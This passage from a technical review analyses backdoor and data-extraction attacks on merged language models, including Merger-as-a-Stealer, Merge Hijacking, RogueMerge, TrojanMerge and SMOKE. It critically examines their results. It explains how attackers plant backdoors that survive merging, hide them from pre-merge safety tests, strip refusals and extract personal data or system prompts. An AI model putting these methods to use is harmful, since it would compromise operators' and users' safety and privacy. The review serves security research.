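| Postal address | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Bitcoin address | 74.0% | 33.5% |
| Phone number | 61.5% | 17.0% |
| Social security number | 38.5% | 35.5% |
| Email address | 17.0% | 35.0% |

The paper suggests that the invented email addresses were harder to extract than the Enron ones because they contained random digits. The figures for Llama count against this. The merged Llama model reproduced 74% of the Bitcoin addresses exactly, even though these are much longer random strings, so something else must have kept its rate for email addresses down to 17%.

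With DPO and SLERP, all five models revealed exactly 76% of the Enron addresses, or 152 of 200. If each address independently had a 76% chance of being extracted, the total for a single model would typically vary by about six addresses, so five models would be very unlikely to reach the same number. Most likely, the same 48 addresses could not count as correct for any model, perhaps because some people shared a name or the scoring rejected unusual formats. Nakka and colleagues had to remove unclear names from the same Enron set before using it. The limit is probably specific to the Enron sample, because Mistral reached 88.5% on the invented people.

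If 48 addresses were impossible to score, the merged models revealed all the others, and the refusal training had erased none of those. Lu and colleagues could have checked this by querying the victim's model after it memorised the addresses and before it learned to refuse, but they report no such test and do not discuss the shared figure. Without the starting rate from such a test, the low rates for some of the invented people are also hard to interpret. The refusal may have partly survived the merge, the merge may have damaged the memory, or the model may never have memorised those details properly.

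### The attacker's questions matched the victim's training data

The attack does not require knowing the personal details in the victim's training data, but the appendix shows that the attacker's examples closely matched the form of that data. Lu and colleagues describe the attack more broadly, as needing no knowledge of the training data and placing no special demands on the attacker.

For email addresses, the researchers wrote ten questions and used them first to make the victim's model memorise the addresses, then to train it to refuse, and finally to train the attacker's model. Three of the attacker's ten compliant openings are identical to the start of the answer that the victim's model had memorised for the same question. The other seven differ only by an added "Yes".

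The attacker's model therefore learned to produce almost the exact words that came before the address in the victim's training data. When Nakka and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model, their best single query succeeded more than twice as often with those words as with only the name. In the Merger-as-a-Stealer experiments, the attacker in effect had the preceding text as well as the name, although the attack is supposed to need only the name. Lu and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not know the victims' names, but they mention no change to the wording of the questions.

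The victim's data was also unusually easy to extract. The victim's model was trained to answer direct requests for each person's email address, and the attacker makes the same kind of request. In a company's records, an address might instead appear in a signature or a list of contacts. The researchers trained the model for eight passes over the data to make sure that it memorised the addresses. If each person appeared in all ten questions, the model saw every address 80 times. Rashid and colleagues had found that ten repetitions were enough to make extraction go from rare to very common. Lu and colleagues openly state that they induced the memorisation, which they needed to study the refusal separately, but their percentages are little guide to how much a company's model would reveal after ordinary training.

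The repeated questions also make the refusal hard to judge. The victim's model learned to refuse ten specific questions, and the paper lists no other wording for the test. A refusal this narrow might have failed on a rephrased question even without a merge. A fairer experiment would train the victim's model on ordinary documents, have someone who had not seen those documents write the attacker's examples, and test the model with new questions before and after merging.

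### Using an expert model as cover

In the main experiments, the attacker's model had no useful skill, so a merging party would have had little reason to accept it. Lu and colleagues therefore also built attack models from three public models derived from Llama-2-13B that specialise in following instructions, mathematics and code. The attacker's coefficient in this test was 0.4. The table compares each original expert with the final merged model under SLERP.

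| Expert used as cover | Benchmark | Original expert | Merged model | Email addresses extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 12.7% | 5.1% | 63.0% |
| WizardLM | HumanEval (code) | 36.6% | 6.1% | 63.0% |
| WizardMath | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.2% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| Code-Alpaca | HumanEval (code) | 23.8% | 20.1% | 27.0% |
| Code-Alpaca | MBPP (code) | 27.6% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

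Lu and colleagues conclude that a merging party could not detect the attack by testing these skills. The code expert is the best evidence for this, since its scores hardly changed, but it also extracted the fewest addresses. The model with WizardLM extracted the most and lost over 80% of its score on HumanEval, which a merging party would probably notice. Some of that loss may come from the merge itself, because a coefficient of 0.4 weakens a benign expert too. Merging the victim's model with the original experts would separate the two effects, but the researchers report no such merge. They also don't report how the attack models performed before merging, when a merging party would decide whether to accept them.

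Exact match may understate the leak in this test. On a measure that gives partial credit for matching sequences, the three merged models scored 79%, 72% and 59%. Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily correct a misspelled domain such as "gmal.cm". If a digit in the random number is wrong, however, the attacker has no way of knowing which one to change.

### One misaligned model in a merge

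The attack builds on a 2024 paper by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, which Lu and colleagues cite as showing that indiscriminate merging can damage the safety training of the original models. Refusing to give personal data is a safety behaviour, so it should be vulnerable in the same way. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), task-vector arithmetic can subtract safety training from a model as well as add it.

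Later results suggest that whether a merged model refuses harmful requests depends largely on which models go into the merge. *AlignMerge* (2025) gives examples in which plainly merged models gave technical hints in reply to harmful requests and did worse on ordinary tasks. In contrast, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairings of five specialist models and found that the merged models complied with almost none of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. All five specialists came from an aligned base that already refused, so the refusal did not depend on any one of them. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) cites other work in which merging improved safety.

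Merger-as-a-Stealer is closer to what Hammoud and colleagues warned about, because the victim's task vector contains the trained refusal to give out these particular addresses, and merging dilutes that refusal. Even merging with a harmless model might weaken this kind of refusal. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their own base models. The merged models' scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic output, fell as the base model's share grew.

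Lu and colleagues report results for the victim's model before merging and after merging with the attacker's model, but not for a control merge with a harmless model at the same coefficient of 0.2. A harmless model might have produced part of the effect just by weakening the refusal. The compliant openings probably caused most of the effect, since the victim's own vector kept 80% of its strength, but the experiments do not measure how much. Guo and colleagues ran this kind of control for PhiMM and found that an ordinary specialist model did not increase the leak.

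The closest later test is *RogueMerge*, in which Zhang and colleagues tried plain fine-tuning as one way to build malicious models for merging. This method was ineffective against merged text generators for all four threats they studied: backdoors, hidden instructions in the input, requests that get round safety training, and extraction of a chatbot's confidential instructions. Lu and colleagues also used plain fine-tuning, but it worked in every case they report. Zhang and colleagues did not test the extraction of personal data, so their result is not a failed replication.

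The difference in difficulty may explain this. Zhang and colleagues say plain fine-tuning failed because it relied on a fixed merging configuration and a small set of attack prompts, while their tests varied the merging methods and used prompts that the attacker had not trained on. In Merger-as-a-Stealer, the attacker has to change only the first few words of an answer in a merge of two models, and the questions had the same wording throughout training. If the attack depends on that shared wording, it should succeed much less often when the attacker has to write the questions without seeing the victim's data.

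## Backdoors in merged text generators, 2025 and 2026

The attacker in Merger-as-a-Stealer had to change only the beginning of an answer, because the victim's model already contained the rest. A backdoor in a text generator usually has to supply the whole answer, such as a particular web address that no other contributor's model would give. Researchers published two attacks designed to do this, Merge Hijacking in 2025 and RogueMerge in 2026.

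### Why a planted text breaks more easily than a planted label

A classifier makes one choice per input, while a text generator makes one for every token. If the planted output has n tokens, the chance that the merged model writes all of it is

P(output) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of the right token, given the trigger and the tokens already written. Take an output of five tokens. If each has a probability of 0.9 after the merge, the whole output appears 59% of the time. If each has a probability of 0.5, it appears 3% of the time. A planted label whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.5 would still appear in half of all attempts.

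Many systems always pick the most probable token instead of sampling. Each token of the planted output then has its own margin, like the attacker's label in the toy classifier, and its own threshold that the coefficient must exceed for the merged model to produce it. Suppose the thresholds for the five tokens are 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35. At a coefficient of 0.3, the model gets the first four tokens right and the last one wrong, and exact match counts the whole output as a failure.

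In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues give a similar account of why attacks designed for classifiers fail on text generators. A classifier has a few labels with wide boundaries between them, so a small change in the weights rarely changes the label an input receives. A generator has a vast number of possible outputs, and only a few count as a successful attack. One wrong token also changes the context for every later token, so small errors grow as the answer gets longer.

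Some long outputs are more fragile than others. Once a model has written "www.google", it will probably add ".com" with or without a backdoor, so the output is most likely to go wrong in the first token or two. In a random password, the earlier tokens don't help predict the later ones. Some attacks can also succeed with many different outputs, since a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

### A backdoor that survived in merged adapters

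An experiment in *LoRATK* (2024) provided early evidence that merging does not always remove a backdoor from a text generator. A mathematics adapter for Llama-2 carried a backdoor that inserted the attacker's content 90% of the time, and still did so 80% of the time after a merge with a clean code adapter. The merged model scored 30.5% on a mathematics test and 19.8% on a code test, compared with 31.4% and 22.8% for a merge of two clean adapters.

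*LoRATK* also describes a way to avoid dilution. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates words to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. If the useful adapter changes only the attention weights and the backdoor adapter changes only the feed-forward weights, a merge can keep both at full strength. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a new test of this method, in which the backdoor stayed active and task accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less. One of the models tested originally refused only 0–2% of harmful requests, so its results reveal little about backdoors that remove refusals. The method also depends on the other contributors leaving the feed-forward weights unchanged, but full fine-tuning changes them.

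### How Merge Hijacking builds its model

In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that requires the public base model and some public datasets, but no information about the other contributors' models or the merging method. They presented it in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics as the first backdoor attack on merged language models, although the adapter experiment in LoRATK came earlier.

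The attacker first fine-tunes two copies of the base model on the same mixture of four datasets. The first copy's examples are all clean, while a fifth of the second copy's examples contain the trigger and have the attacker's output as the answer. Subtracting the first copy's weights from the second's gives a backdoor vector. LoBAM extracts its planted change in much the same way, but Yuan and colleagues use several unrelated tasks so that the trigger works in any kind of text.

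Next, the attacker thins out the vector by ranking all the changes by size, keeping each one with a probability p that rises with its rank, and setting the others to zero. This probability ranges from 0.5 for the smallest changes to 0.9 for the largest. As in DARE, the attacker then scales up the surviving changes, in this case by dividing each one by its own p. For example, if the smallest change is 0.001, it becomes either 0 or 0.002, and if the largest is 0.09, it becomes either 0 or 0.1. About 70% of the changes survive, so the vector is still fairly dense, although it is called sparse.

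The attacker then enlarges the thinned vector and adds it to the base model:

tampered base model = base model + k × thinned backdoor vector

Most of the experiments used k = 2, which would be enough to make the backdoor work in the toy classifier at a coefficient of 0.3.

Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the tampered base model on the task they will advertise for the upload, again including some examples that contain the trigger. LoBAM enlarges its backdoor after all training is over, but Merge Hijacking continues training after the enlargement, so the model can relearn skills that the enlarged vector damaged.

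### What Merge Hijacking achieved, and on which tasks

The main experiments covered Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. Each merge combined one model for each of three classification tasks: deciding whether two sentences mean the same, deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and recognising hate speech in tweets. The models write their labels as text. The attacker supplied the model for comparing sentences, and the planted output was the single word "merging", whatever the question. Because that output is hardly longer than a label, the main experiments barely tested whether a backdoor can survive while a model generates text token by token.

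Yuan and colleagues merged the models by task arithmetic, DARE, DELLA and Model Breadcrumbs. DELLA is a version of DARE that drops small weight changes more often than large ones, and Model Breadcrumbs removes both the smallest and the largest changes. Under task arithmetic, the attack success rate was 100% on every task for all three base models. Under the other methods, it ranged from 89.2% to 96.8%.

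The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B under task arithmetic. The ASR was the same on all three tasks. The other columns give the merged model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

| Attack | ASR | Comparing sentences | QNLI | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.8% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| BadNets | 0% | 68.2% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| BadMerging | 0% | 67.0% | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| LoBAM, k = 2 | 0.4% | 54.6% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
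| LoBAM, k = 3.5 | 100% | 50.6% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| Merge Hijacking, k = 2 | 100% | 74.4% | 84.6% | 84.8% |

LoBAM could also make the backdoor survive, but only by ruining the model's accuracy. Before merging, its uploaded model scored 6% with k = 2 and 0% with k = 3.5 on a sentence-comparison task, while the Merge Hijacking model scored 80.8%, the same as a clean one. Yin and colleagues reported no accuracy figures for LoBAM, so these scores are useful evidence that its enlargement can badly damage a language model. The BadMerging row is less informative because its ASR was already zero before merging, so the adapted version never planted a working backdoor. Yuan and colleagues left out the optimised trigger, which was half of the original attack.

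The paper also tests the method with individual steps removed. Without the final training, the ASR stayed at 100%, but accuracy on QNLI fell to 72.2%. Without the thinning, the ASR fell to about 33%, a surprisingly large effect for a step that leaves the expected value of every change the same. The paper explains that thinning removes noise from the backdoor vector.

The effect of k is also puzzling. On the attacker's own task, the ASR rose from 0% with k = 1 to 55.6% with k = 1.5 and 100% with k = 2. On the other two tasks, it was already 100% with k = 1, although the attacker had taken all the triggered training examples from its own task. Yuan and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

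Two smaller experiments tested open generation, where the model normally writes a long answer. In the first, the researchers trained a malicious model on the GSM8K mathematics problems and merged it with a public code model. The ASR was 97.4% on GSM8K and 93.0% on programming problems from CodeContests, and the merged model solved about as many problems as a clean merge. In the second, they merged a malicious model with two public mathematics models, one of them from NVIDIA. The backdoor worked on 76.8% of GSM8K problems and 81.2% of sentence pairs. These rates are lower, but the merge used models that other people had trained for their own purposes. The researchers mention no change to the planted output in either experiment, so the backdoor apparently still had to produce only one word.

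They tested longer outputs on the three classification tasks, and the ASR fell as the output grew. They say this happened because the merged models had learned to give very short answers and stopped before finishing the planted text. The formula for P(output) also predicts a fall, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

Some of the figures look like copying errors. The three success rates under Model Breadcrumbs are identical for Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. In a test with two malicious models in one merge, all six reported success rates match accuracy figures from a different table in the paper. The main finding does not depend on these numbers, but the claim that two attackers can succeed in the same merge has no reliable support.

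### Training against simulated merges

Merge Hijacking and LoBAM make the backdoor larger and rely on enough of it surviving the merge. RogueMerge, which Jinghuai Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, instead trains the attacker's model so that the attack works after a merge. It extends the idea behind BadMerging, of which Zhang was also the first author. BadMerging simulated different merging coefficients during training, and RogueMerge also simulates the changes that other contributors make to the weights.

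If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and A for the attacker's task vector, the merged model is θ₀ + λA + N, where N is the combined effect of everyone else's vectors. The attacker knows neither λ nor N. RogueMerge looks for the vector A that solves

minimise over A: average over λ of [ maximum over N, with |N| ≤ r, of L(θ₀ + λA + N) ]

L is the loss on the attacker's examples, which is low when the model gives the planted output. The number r limits the size of the simulated interference.

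In each training step, the attacker first draws a coefficient at random from the range that merging parties commonly use. The attacker then approximates the interference within the limit that harms the attack most by taking one step in the direction in which L rises fastest. Finally, the attacker adjusts A so that the planted output appears despite that interference. Two further terms in the objective keep the uploaded model good at its advertised task and the simulated merged model good at ordinary requests.

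A first-order approximation shows what this rewards. If g is the gradient, which measures how steeply L rises as the weights change, the loss under the worst interference is about

L(θ₀ + λA) + r × |g|

The attacker therefore needs weights where the loss is low and nearly flat, so that the planted output survives a shift of the weights in almost any direction, including shifts the attacker never simulated.

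### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Adding random noise to the weights during training would be simpler, but it would be almost the same as training without noise. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Noise of length r therefore typically changes the loss by only about r × |g| / √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The LoRA adapters for Llama-3-8B in these experiments have about 60 million weights, so random noise would have an effect about 7,700 times smaller than the worst interference of the same size.

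Zhang and colleagues' attack for extracting hidden instructions succeeded 78% of the time with a worst-case search, but less than 30% of the time when they replaced the search with random noise. The noise worked poorly with or without a limit on its size. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* reports a similar result for a different attack, whose success rate on merged Llama models was at most 12.5% with random shifts in the weights and over 93% with a search for the worst shift.

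The task vectors of honest contributors seem to interfere with an attack far more than random noise of the same length would, though far less than in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues measured their average cosine similarity with the attack as −0.01 for backdoors and 0.006 for requests that get round safety training. These values are tiny, but two random vectors with 60 million dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.0001.

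### Prompts that the attacker has not seen

A model trained on a few thousand attack prompts may respond only to prompts much like them. RogueMerge adds a term that penalises this:

training loss = average of ℓ(x) + ρ × average of |ℓ(x + νd) − ℓ(x)| / ν

Here x is a prompt, ℓ(x) is the loss on it, ν is a small step and d is the direction in which changing the prompt raises the loss fastest. Words cannot change by small amounts, so the method applies the step to the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the words inside the model. The second part of the formula measures how quickly the attack stops working as the prompt moves away from the training example, and ρ is the weight on this part.

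The term comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst collection of prompts within a set distance of the known ones. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their shortcut, but the bound is tight only when that distance is small. The term should therefore help mainly with rewordings of familiar prompts.

In their tests on extracting hidden instructions, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on 10% of new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. Adding simulated merges raised this to 63%, and adding the extra term raised it to 78%. On prompts from other sources, the rates were 13.5%, 71.5% and 78%. The simulated merges made the larger difference in both cases, and the extra term helped more on prompts from the training source.

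### RogueMerge on four merged models

In the main test, Zhang and colleagues merged four versions of Llama-3-8B, specialised in following instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine. The attacker supplied the instruction-following model. The backdoor was meant to make the merged model output a specific web address whenever the prompt contained a made-up trigger word, and an attempt counted as a success only if the exact address appeared. The attacker had not used the test prompts or any data from the other three tasks.

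The table gives the backdoor's ASR after merging. The first five columns of figures are for prompts from the attacker's own task. AIM is a merging method that adjusts each weight according to how strongly the model uses it.

| Attack | Task arithmetic | TIES | DELLA | AIM | Average, own task | Average, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
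| Merge Hijacking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoBAM | 13% | 26% | 45% | 6% | 22.5% | 51.9% |
| RogueMerge | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The ordinarily fine-tuned model gave the address every time before the merge and never after it, as expected from the token-by-token argument. LoBAM worked better on other people's tasks than on the attacker's own. This may be because Zhang and colleagues extracted its backdoor using a different task, such as mathematics, which was also among the other tasks in the test.

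Each rate for the attacker's own task comes from 100 prompts, so a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 97%. The attack was less reliable in merges of another base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, where its ASR was 73% on the attacker's task and 88.7% on the other tasks.

A merging party would have had no reason to reject the malicious model for poor performance. Before merging, it scored 2.32 times as high as the base model on following instructions, and a clean specialist scored 2.26 times as high. LoBAM's backdoored model scored only 0.71 times as high as the base model, which again shows that enlargement can damage performance.

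After merging, the model with the RogueMerge backdoor averaged 132% of the base model's performance over the four tasks, compared with 123% for the clean merge. Most of that difference comes from following instructions, where the backdoored model scored 36.3% and the clean merge 29.7%. The other three scores changed by about one percentage point or less. Zhang and colleagues credit the training under simulated merges, which helped both the backdoor and the skill in the attacker's model survive the merge.

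### Why Merge Hijacking scored zero

Merge Hijacking had an attack success rate of 100% in its inventors' tests on Llama-3-8B but 0% in these tests. The merging method and the coefficients don't explain the gap, because both groups used task arithmetic and gave the attacker's model a similar coefficient, about 0.33 in the inventors' tests and 0.3 in these.

The planted output in Merge Hijacking's original backdoor is a single word, whereas a web address has several tokens and must be exactly right. The length of the model's ordinary answers is probably not the cause, because the one-word backdoor also worked on mathematics problems that call for long answers.

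The models in the merge also differed in how much training they received. Yuan and colleagues trained each one on 500 examples in their main tests, while Zhang and colleagues used 20,000. More training probably gave the other models larger task vectors, which would interfere more with the attack. It also made Merge Hijacking's final training step much longer, with more opportunity to overwrite the enlarged backdoor vector. The number of datasets used to extract that vector can hardly be the main reason for the difference in results. Zhang and colleagues used one additional dataset instead of four, but Yuan and colleagues still reached about 87% with a single dataset.

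No experiment varies these conditions one at a time. Running Merge Hijacking with its original one-word output in the larger merge would show how much the longer output matters. Until then, the 0% is evidence that the method does not work unchanged in a harder setting, not that the original results were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two older attacks against a rival they had invented themselves. They kept the original settings for both and report that further tuning brought only small gains, but researchers have more reason to perfect their own method than a competitor's. The same caution applies to the tests by Yuan and colleagues, in which LoBAM with k = 2 almost never worked on Llama-3-8B, while Merge Hijacking always did. LoBAM did better than Merge Hijacking in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

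A third group also had trouble adapting Merge Hijacking to longer answers. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* describes a version meant to make merged models comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Its ASR after merging was at most 46.7%, and it was zero for Qwen-3.5-9B. Merging was only part of the problem, because the researchers had also trained this version to hide its backdoor before the merge, and its ASR was at most 48.3% even then. This baseline, too, was built by researchers who were proposing a competing attack.

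### Extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions

RogueMerge can also make a merged model reveal its system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a chatbot and normally hides from users. These may contain business rules or other confidential text. The attacker trains the contributed model on examples in which a user asks for its instructions and the model repeats them word for word. The rest of the method is the same as for the backdoor, except that there is no secret trigger, so anyone who sends the merged model a suitable request can extract the prompt.

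The test used system prompts and requests that the attacker had not trained on, and counted a success only if the model reproduced the whole prompt exactly. Averaged over the same four merging methods, the success rate was 7.8% for a clean merge, 16.3% with Merge Hijacking, 39.8% with LoBAM and 78% with RogueMerge. On prompts from other sources, including some with explicit instructions against disclosure, RogueMerge succeeded 78.9% of the time. With five attempts, its success rate under task arithmetic was 87% for prompts from the familiar source and 93.5% for the others. Five attempts also raised the rate for a clean merge, to 21% and 25.5% respectively.

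These rates are possible for such long outputs because the text is already in the model's input, and language models are good at copying. To copy a 200-token prompt without error 78% of the time, a model needs an average probability of about 0.999 per token. As in Merger-as-a-Stealer, the attack mainly has to get the model to start the output. A backdoor that outputs a web address, by contrast, has to retrieve the address from weights that the merge has changed.

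System prompt extraction threatens the operator's confidentiality, not the privacy of people in another contributor's training data, because the system prompt is supplied with each conversation and was never in the merged weights. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether training against simulated merges would also help an attacker extract memorised personal data. The same method also raised the average success rate of instructions hidden in the input from 29.5% to 48.3%, and of requests designed to get round safety training from 2% to 77.3%.

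## Models that are harmless alone and harmful once merged, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, researchers have built models that pass tests on their own but make the merged model harmful. These models evade the obvious precaution of testing every contributed model and merging only those that pass. That precaution can catch other backdoors built to survive a merge, because they are usually active in the contributed model too.

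### Why two safe changes can add up to an unsafe one

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests as long as a certain number inside it stays below 1, and the base model's number is 0. Two contributors each supply a task vector that adds 0.6. Each contributed model refuses, so both pass a safety test. If the merging party adds both vectors at full strength, the number rises to 1.2 and the merged model complies.

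Averaging the two models would give 0.6, which is still safe, because the average of two numbers below a threshold is also below it. But a real model's behaviour depends on many weights at once, so even averaging can be unsafe. Let x be the damage to the refusal and y a second change that hides the damage. The model complies only if x minus the absolute value of y is above 1.

| Model | x | y | x minus the size of y | Harmful request |
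|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | +1 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Model B | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Average of A and B | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Complies |
| Average of A and the base model | 0.75 | +0.5 | 0.25 | Refuses |
| 90% A and 10% B | 1.5 | +0.8 | 0.7 | Refuses |

In an equal merge of A and B, the two hiding changes cancel and the damage remains. No amount of querying A or B alone would reveal this. The attack is difficult because, as the last two rows show, the merging party must choose both models and give them similar coefficients.

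### MergeBackdoor: a backdoor split across several models

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, describes MergeBackdoor, an attack that trains models together so that a backdoor appears only when someone merges them. In the more familiar attack, a single model that is already harmful spoils the merge.

The attacker must supply at least two models, and the backdoor needs a trigger. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on ViT (an image classifier), BERT, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, using six image datasets and six text datasets. They merged the models by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. Before merging, triggered inputs produced the attacker's label no more often than random guessing would, about 10% of the time for a task with ten classes. After merging, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%. The researchers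 also report that accuracy on ordinary inputs was comparable to that of normally trained models before and after merging.

Changing the merge settings offered little protection. The attack success rate stayed high at every setting where the merged model kept its normal accuracy. But all twelve datasets are classification tasks, so the results are weak evidence about backdoors that have to produce long answers.

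Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, object that MergeBackdoor's attacker has to control every specialised model in the merge. This objection seems too strong, because Wang and colleagues also merged their ViT and BERT models with clean ones and found that the backdoor still worked. The attacker still has to get at least two models into the same merge, which is much harder on a public hub than getting one model chosen.

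### TrojanMerge: broken safety training without a trigger

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* introduced TrojanMerge in April 2026. TrojanMerge also splits an attack between two models, but it needs no trigger, so the merged model complies with harmful requests from anyone.

Let D be a change to the weights that would disable a model's refusals. TrojanMerge requires the two planted changes to average to D, so they must have the form

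change in first model = D + R  and  change in second model = D − R

where R hides the effect of D in each model, like y in the example. In an equal merge, R cancels and D remains.

The researchers used a chat model and an instruction-tuned model from each of the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They merged models using task arithmetic. The table gives the share of 520 AdvBench requests that drew a harmful answer, first for the original models and then for the tampered ones.

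| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 3.1% / 26.3% | 1.0% / 23.3% | 25.0% / 23.1% |
| Instruction-tuned model alone | 8.1% / 29.0% | 1.9% / 3.1% | 21.9% / 26.2% |
| The two merged | 1.9% / 71.9% | 3.1% / 81.0% | 24.0% / 85.4% |

The attack clearly works, but the tampered models are less safe on their own than the paper suggests. It describes them as comparable in safety to the originals, yet three of the six gave harmful answers in 23–29% of cases, up from 1–8%. Anyone who tested those three against the originals would notice. The paper's introduction also overstates the effect by citing a rise from 1.9% to 85.4%, which compares the clean Llama 2 merge with the tampered Mistral merge. Within a single model family, the rise was 61 to 78 percentage points.

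Tampering also lowered the six models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 5 to 16 points. The Mistral chat model fell from 64.1% to 48.1%, a drop that would make many users look for another model, though the paper calls the losses minimal.

TrojanMerge worked with all four merging algorithms tested. Averaged over the three model families, the share of requests that got harmful answers ranged from 73.6% with KnOTS, which aligns the task vectors before combining them, to 79.4% with task arithmetic. These figures favour the attacker because the researchers searched for the most harmful merge settings wherever they had not fixed them in advance. When they scaled the combined task vector by 0.4 instead of 1, the merged Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to 20.0% of requests, slightly fewer than the tampered chat model alone. When one Mistral model received 90% of the weight, the rate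 fell to 46.9%. DARE with a drop rate of 80% reduced the rate to 14.2% for Llama 3, but Mistral stayed above 63%.

The researchers also tried a safety-aware merging method by Hammoud and colleagues, which uses safety data to choose the coefficients. It gave almost all the weight to one of the two tampered models. The researchers count this as a failure of the defence because the result is hardly a merge, but this weighting would also largely prevent the attack, since the second model is almost absent. They report no harmful-answer rate for this case.

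*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed a sharper contrast with two LoRA adapters, one for Shakespearean style and one for mathematics. With either adapter alone, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B gave no harmful answers to the AdvBench test requests. With both at full strength, one automatic judge classified 98–100% of the answers as harmful and another classified 80–91% as harmful. The training examples also came from AdvBench, so HarmBench, a different collection, is the better test. On HarmBench, the second judge classified 1–11% of answers as harmful with one adapter and 48–69% with both. With a single adapter, MMLU scores stayed within 1.3 points of the original models' scores, so a check of general knowledge would not have exposed the adapters.

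Ding also combined each adapter with an unrelated coding adapter on Llama-3-8B, and neither combination broke the refusals as the intended pair had. The coding adapter alone raised the share of harmful answers from 5.6% to 16.0%. Adding the style adapter raised it only to 16.4%, and adding the mathematics adapter instead lowered it to 4.3%.

### SMOKE: one prepared model is enough

An attack that needs two models fails if the merging party picks only one of them. SMOKE, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, needs only one, and the attacker controls nothing else in the merge. The contributed model refuses harmful requests even when they contain the attack's trigger, while the merged model should comply only when the trigger is present.

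The explanation is geometric. Think of every setting of the weights at which a model refuses triggered requests as a safe region. A merge moves the attacker's model by some distance, at most ρ, as the other task vectors come in and the merging method alters the attacker's own. If the attacker's model starts at distance D inside the edge of the region, then

distance of the merged model from the edge ≥ D − ρ

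If D is greater than ρ, the merged model stays inside the region where it refuses. A model with a backdoor that merging can activate must therefore lie within ρ of the edge. Chen and colleagues prove that such a model exists, assuming that at least one possible merge pushes outwards across the edge. The proof does not show that a single model would work with many different partners. A second theorem bounds how badly the attack can do in unfamiliar merges, assuming that the other models' combined change has low rank, which may not be true of fully fine-tuned models.

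The evidence that SMOKE works when merged with unfamiliar models is therefore experimental. During training, the attacker simulates merges that suppress the backdoor as strongly as possible, much as in RogueMerge, but also trains the unmerged model to refuse. Chen and colleagues tested three base models, merging each attack model with one or two specialised models using task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. They used 120 AdvBench requests that the attacker had not trained on.

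They scored the answers with two tests. The phrase test counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The other test uses GPT-5.4 to check whether the answer is actually harmful. Each range in the table covers all the merges of one base model.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model alone, with or without trigger, both tests | 0% | 0% | 0% |
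| Merged, with trigger, phrase test | 91–94% | 86–89% | 93–96% |
| Merged, with trigger, GPT-5.4 | 76–81% | 72–83% | 82–86% |
| Merged, without trigger, phrase test | 8–18% | 3–4% | 0% |
| Merged, without trigger, GPT-5.4 | 10–18% | 2–33% | 0% |

The backdoor was best hidden in Qwen, where the merged model refused every request without the trigger. The Llama merges complied with 8–18% of such requests, as measured by the phrase test, compared with 2.5% for clean merges.

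The two tests differ most on Gemma merged by TIES, where about 4% of untriggered requests succeeded according to the phrase test and about a third according to GPT-5.4. The phrase list probably explains much of this gap. It includes ordinary expressions such as "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer that uses one of them counts as a refusal. A merging party that relied on this simple test could miss a serious loss of safety that occurs without a trigger.

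The attacker offers the SMOKE model as a safety specialist, and it performs like one on standard tests. The Llama version scored 100% for safety on HarmBench, compared with 71.3% for the base model. Adding it to a merge with coding and multilingual models raised the merged model's safety score from 73.8% to 83.3%. The merged model's coding score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%, but someone merging models might accept that loss and keep the compromised model because it improves the safety score.

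The attack worked across a wide range of coefficients. With Qwen and one other model under task arithmetic, the attack success rate on the phrase test was at least 91.7% at every coefficient tried from 0.4 to 1.4. Plain averaging weakened the attack in large enough merges.

| Qwen models averaged, including the attacker's | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with trigger | 91.7% | 87.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

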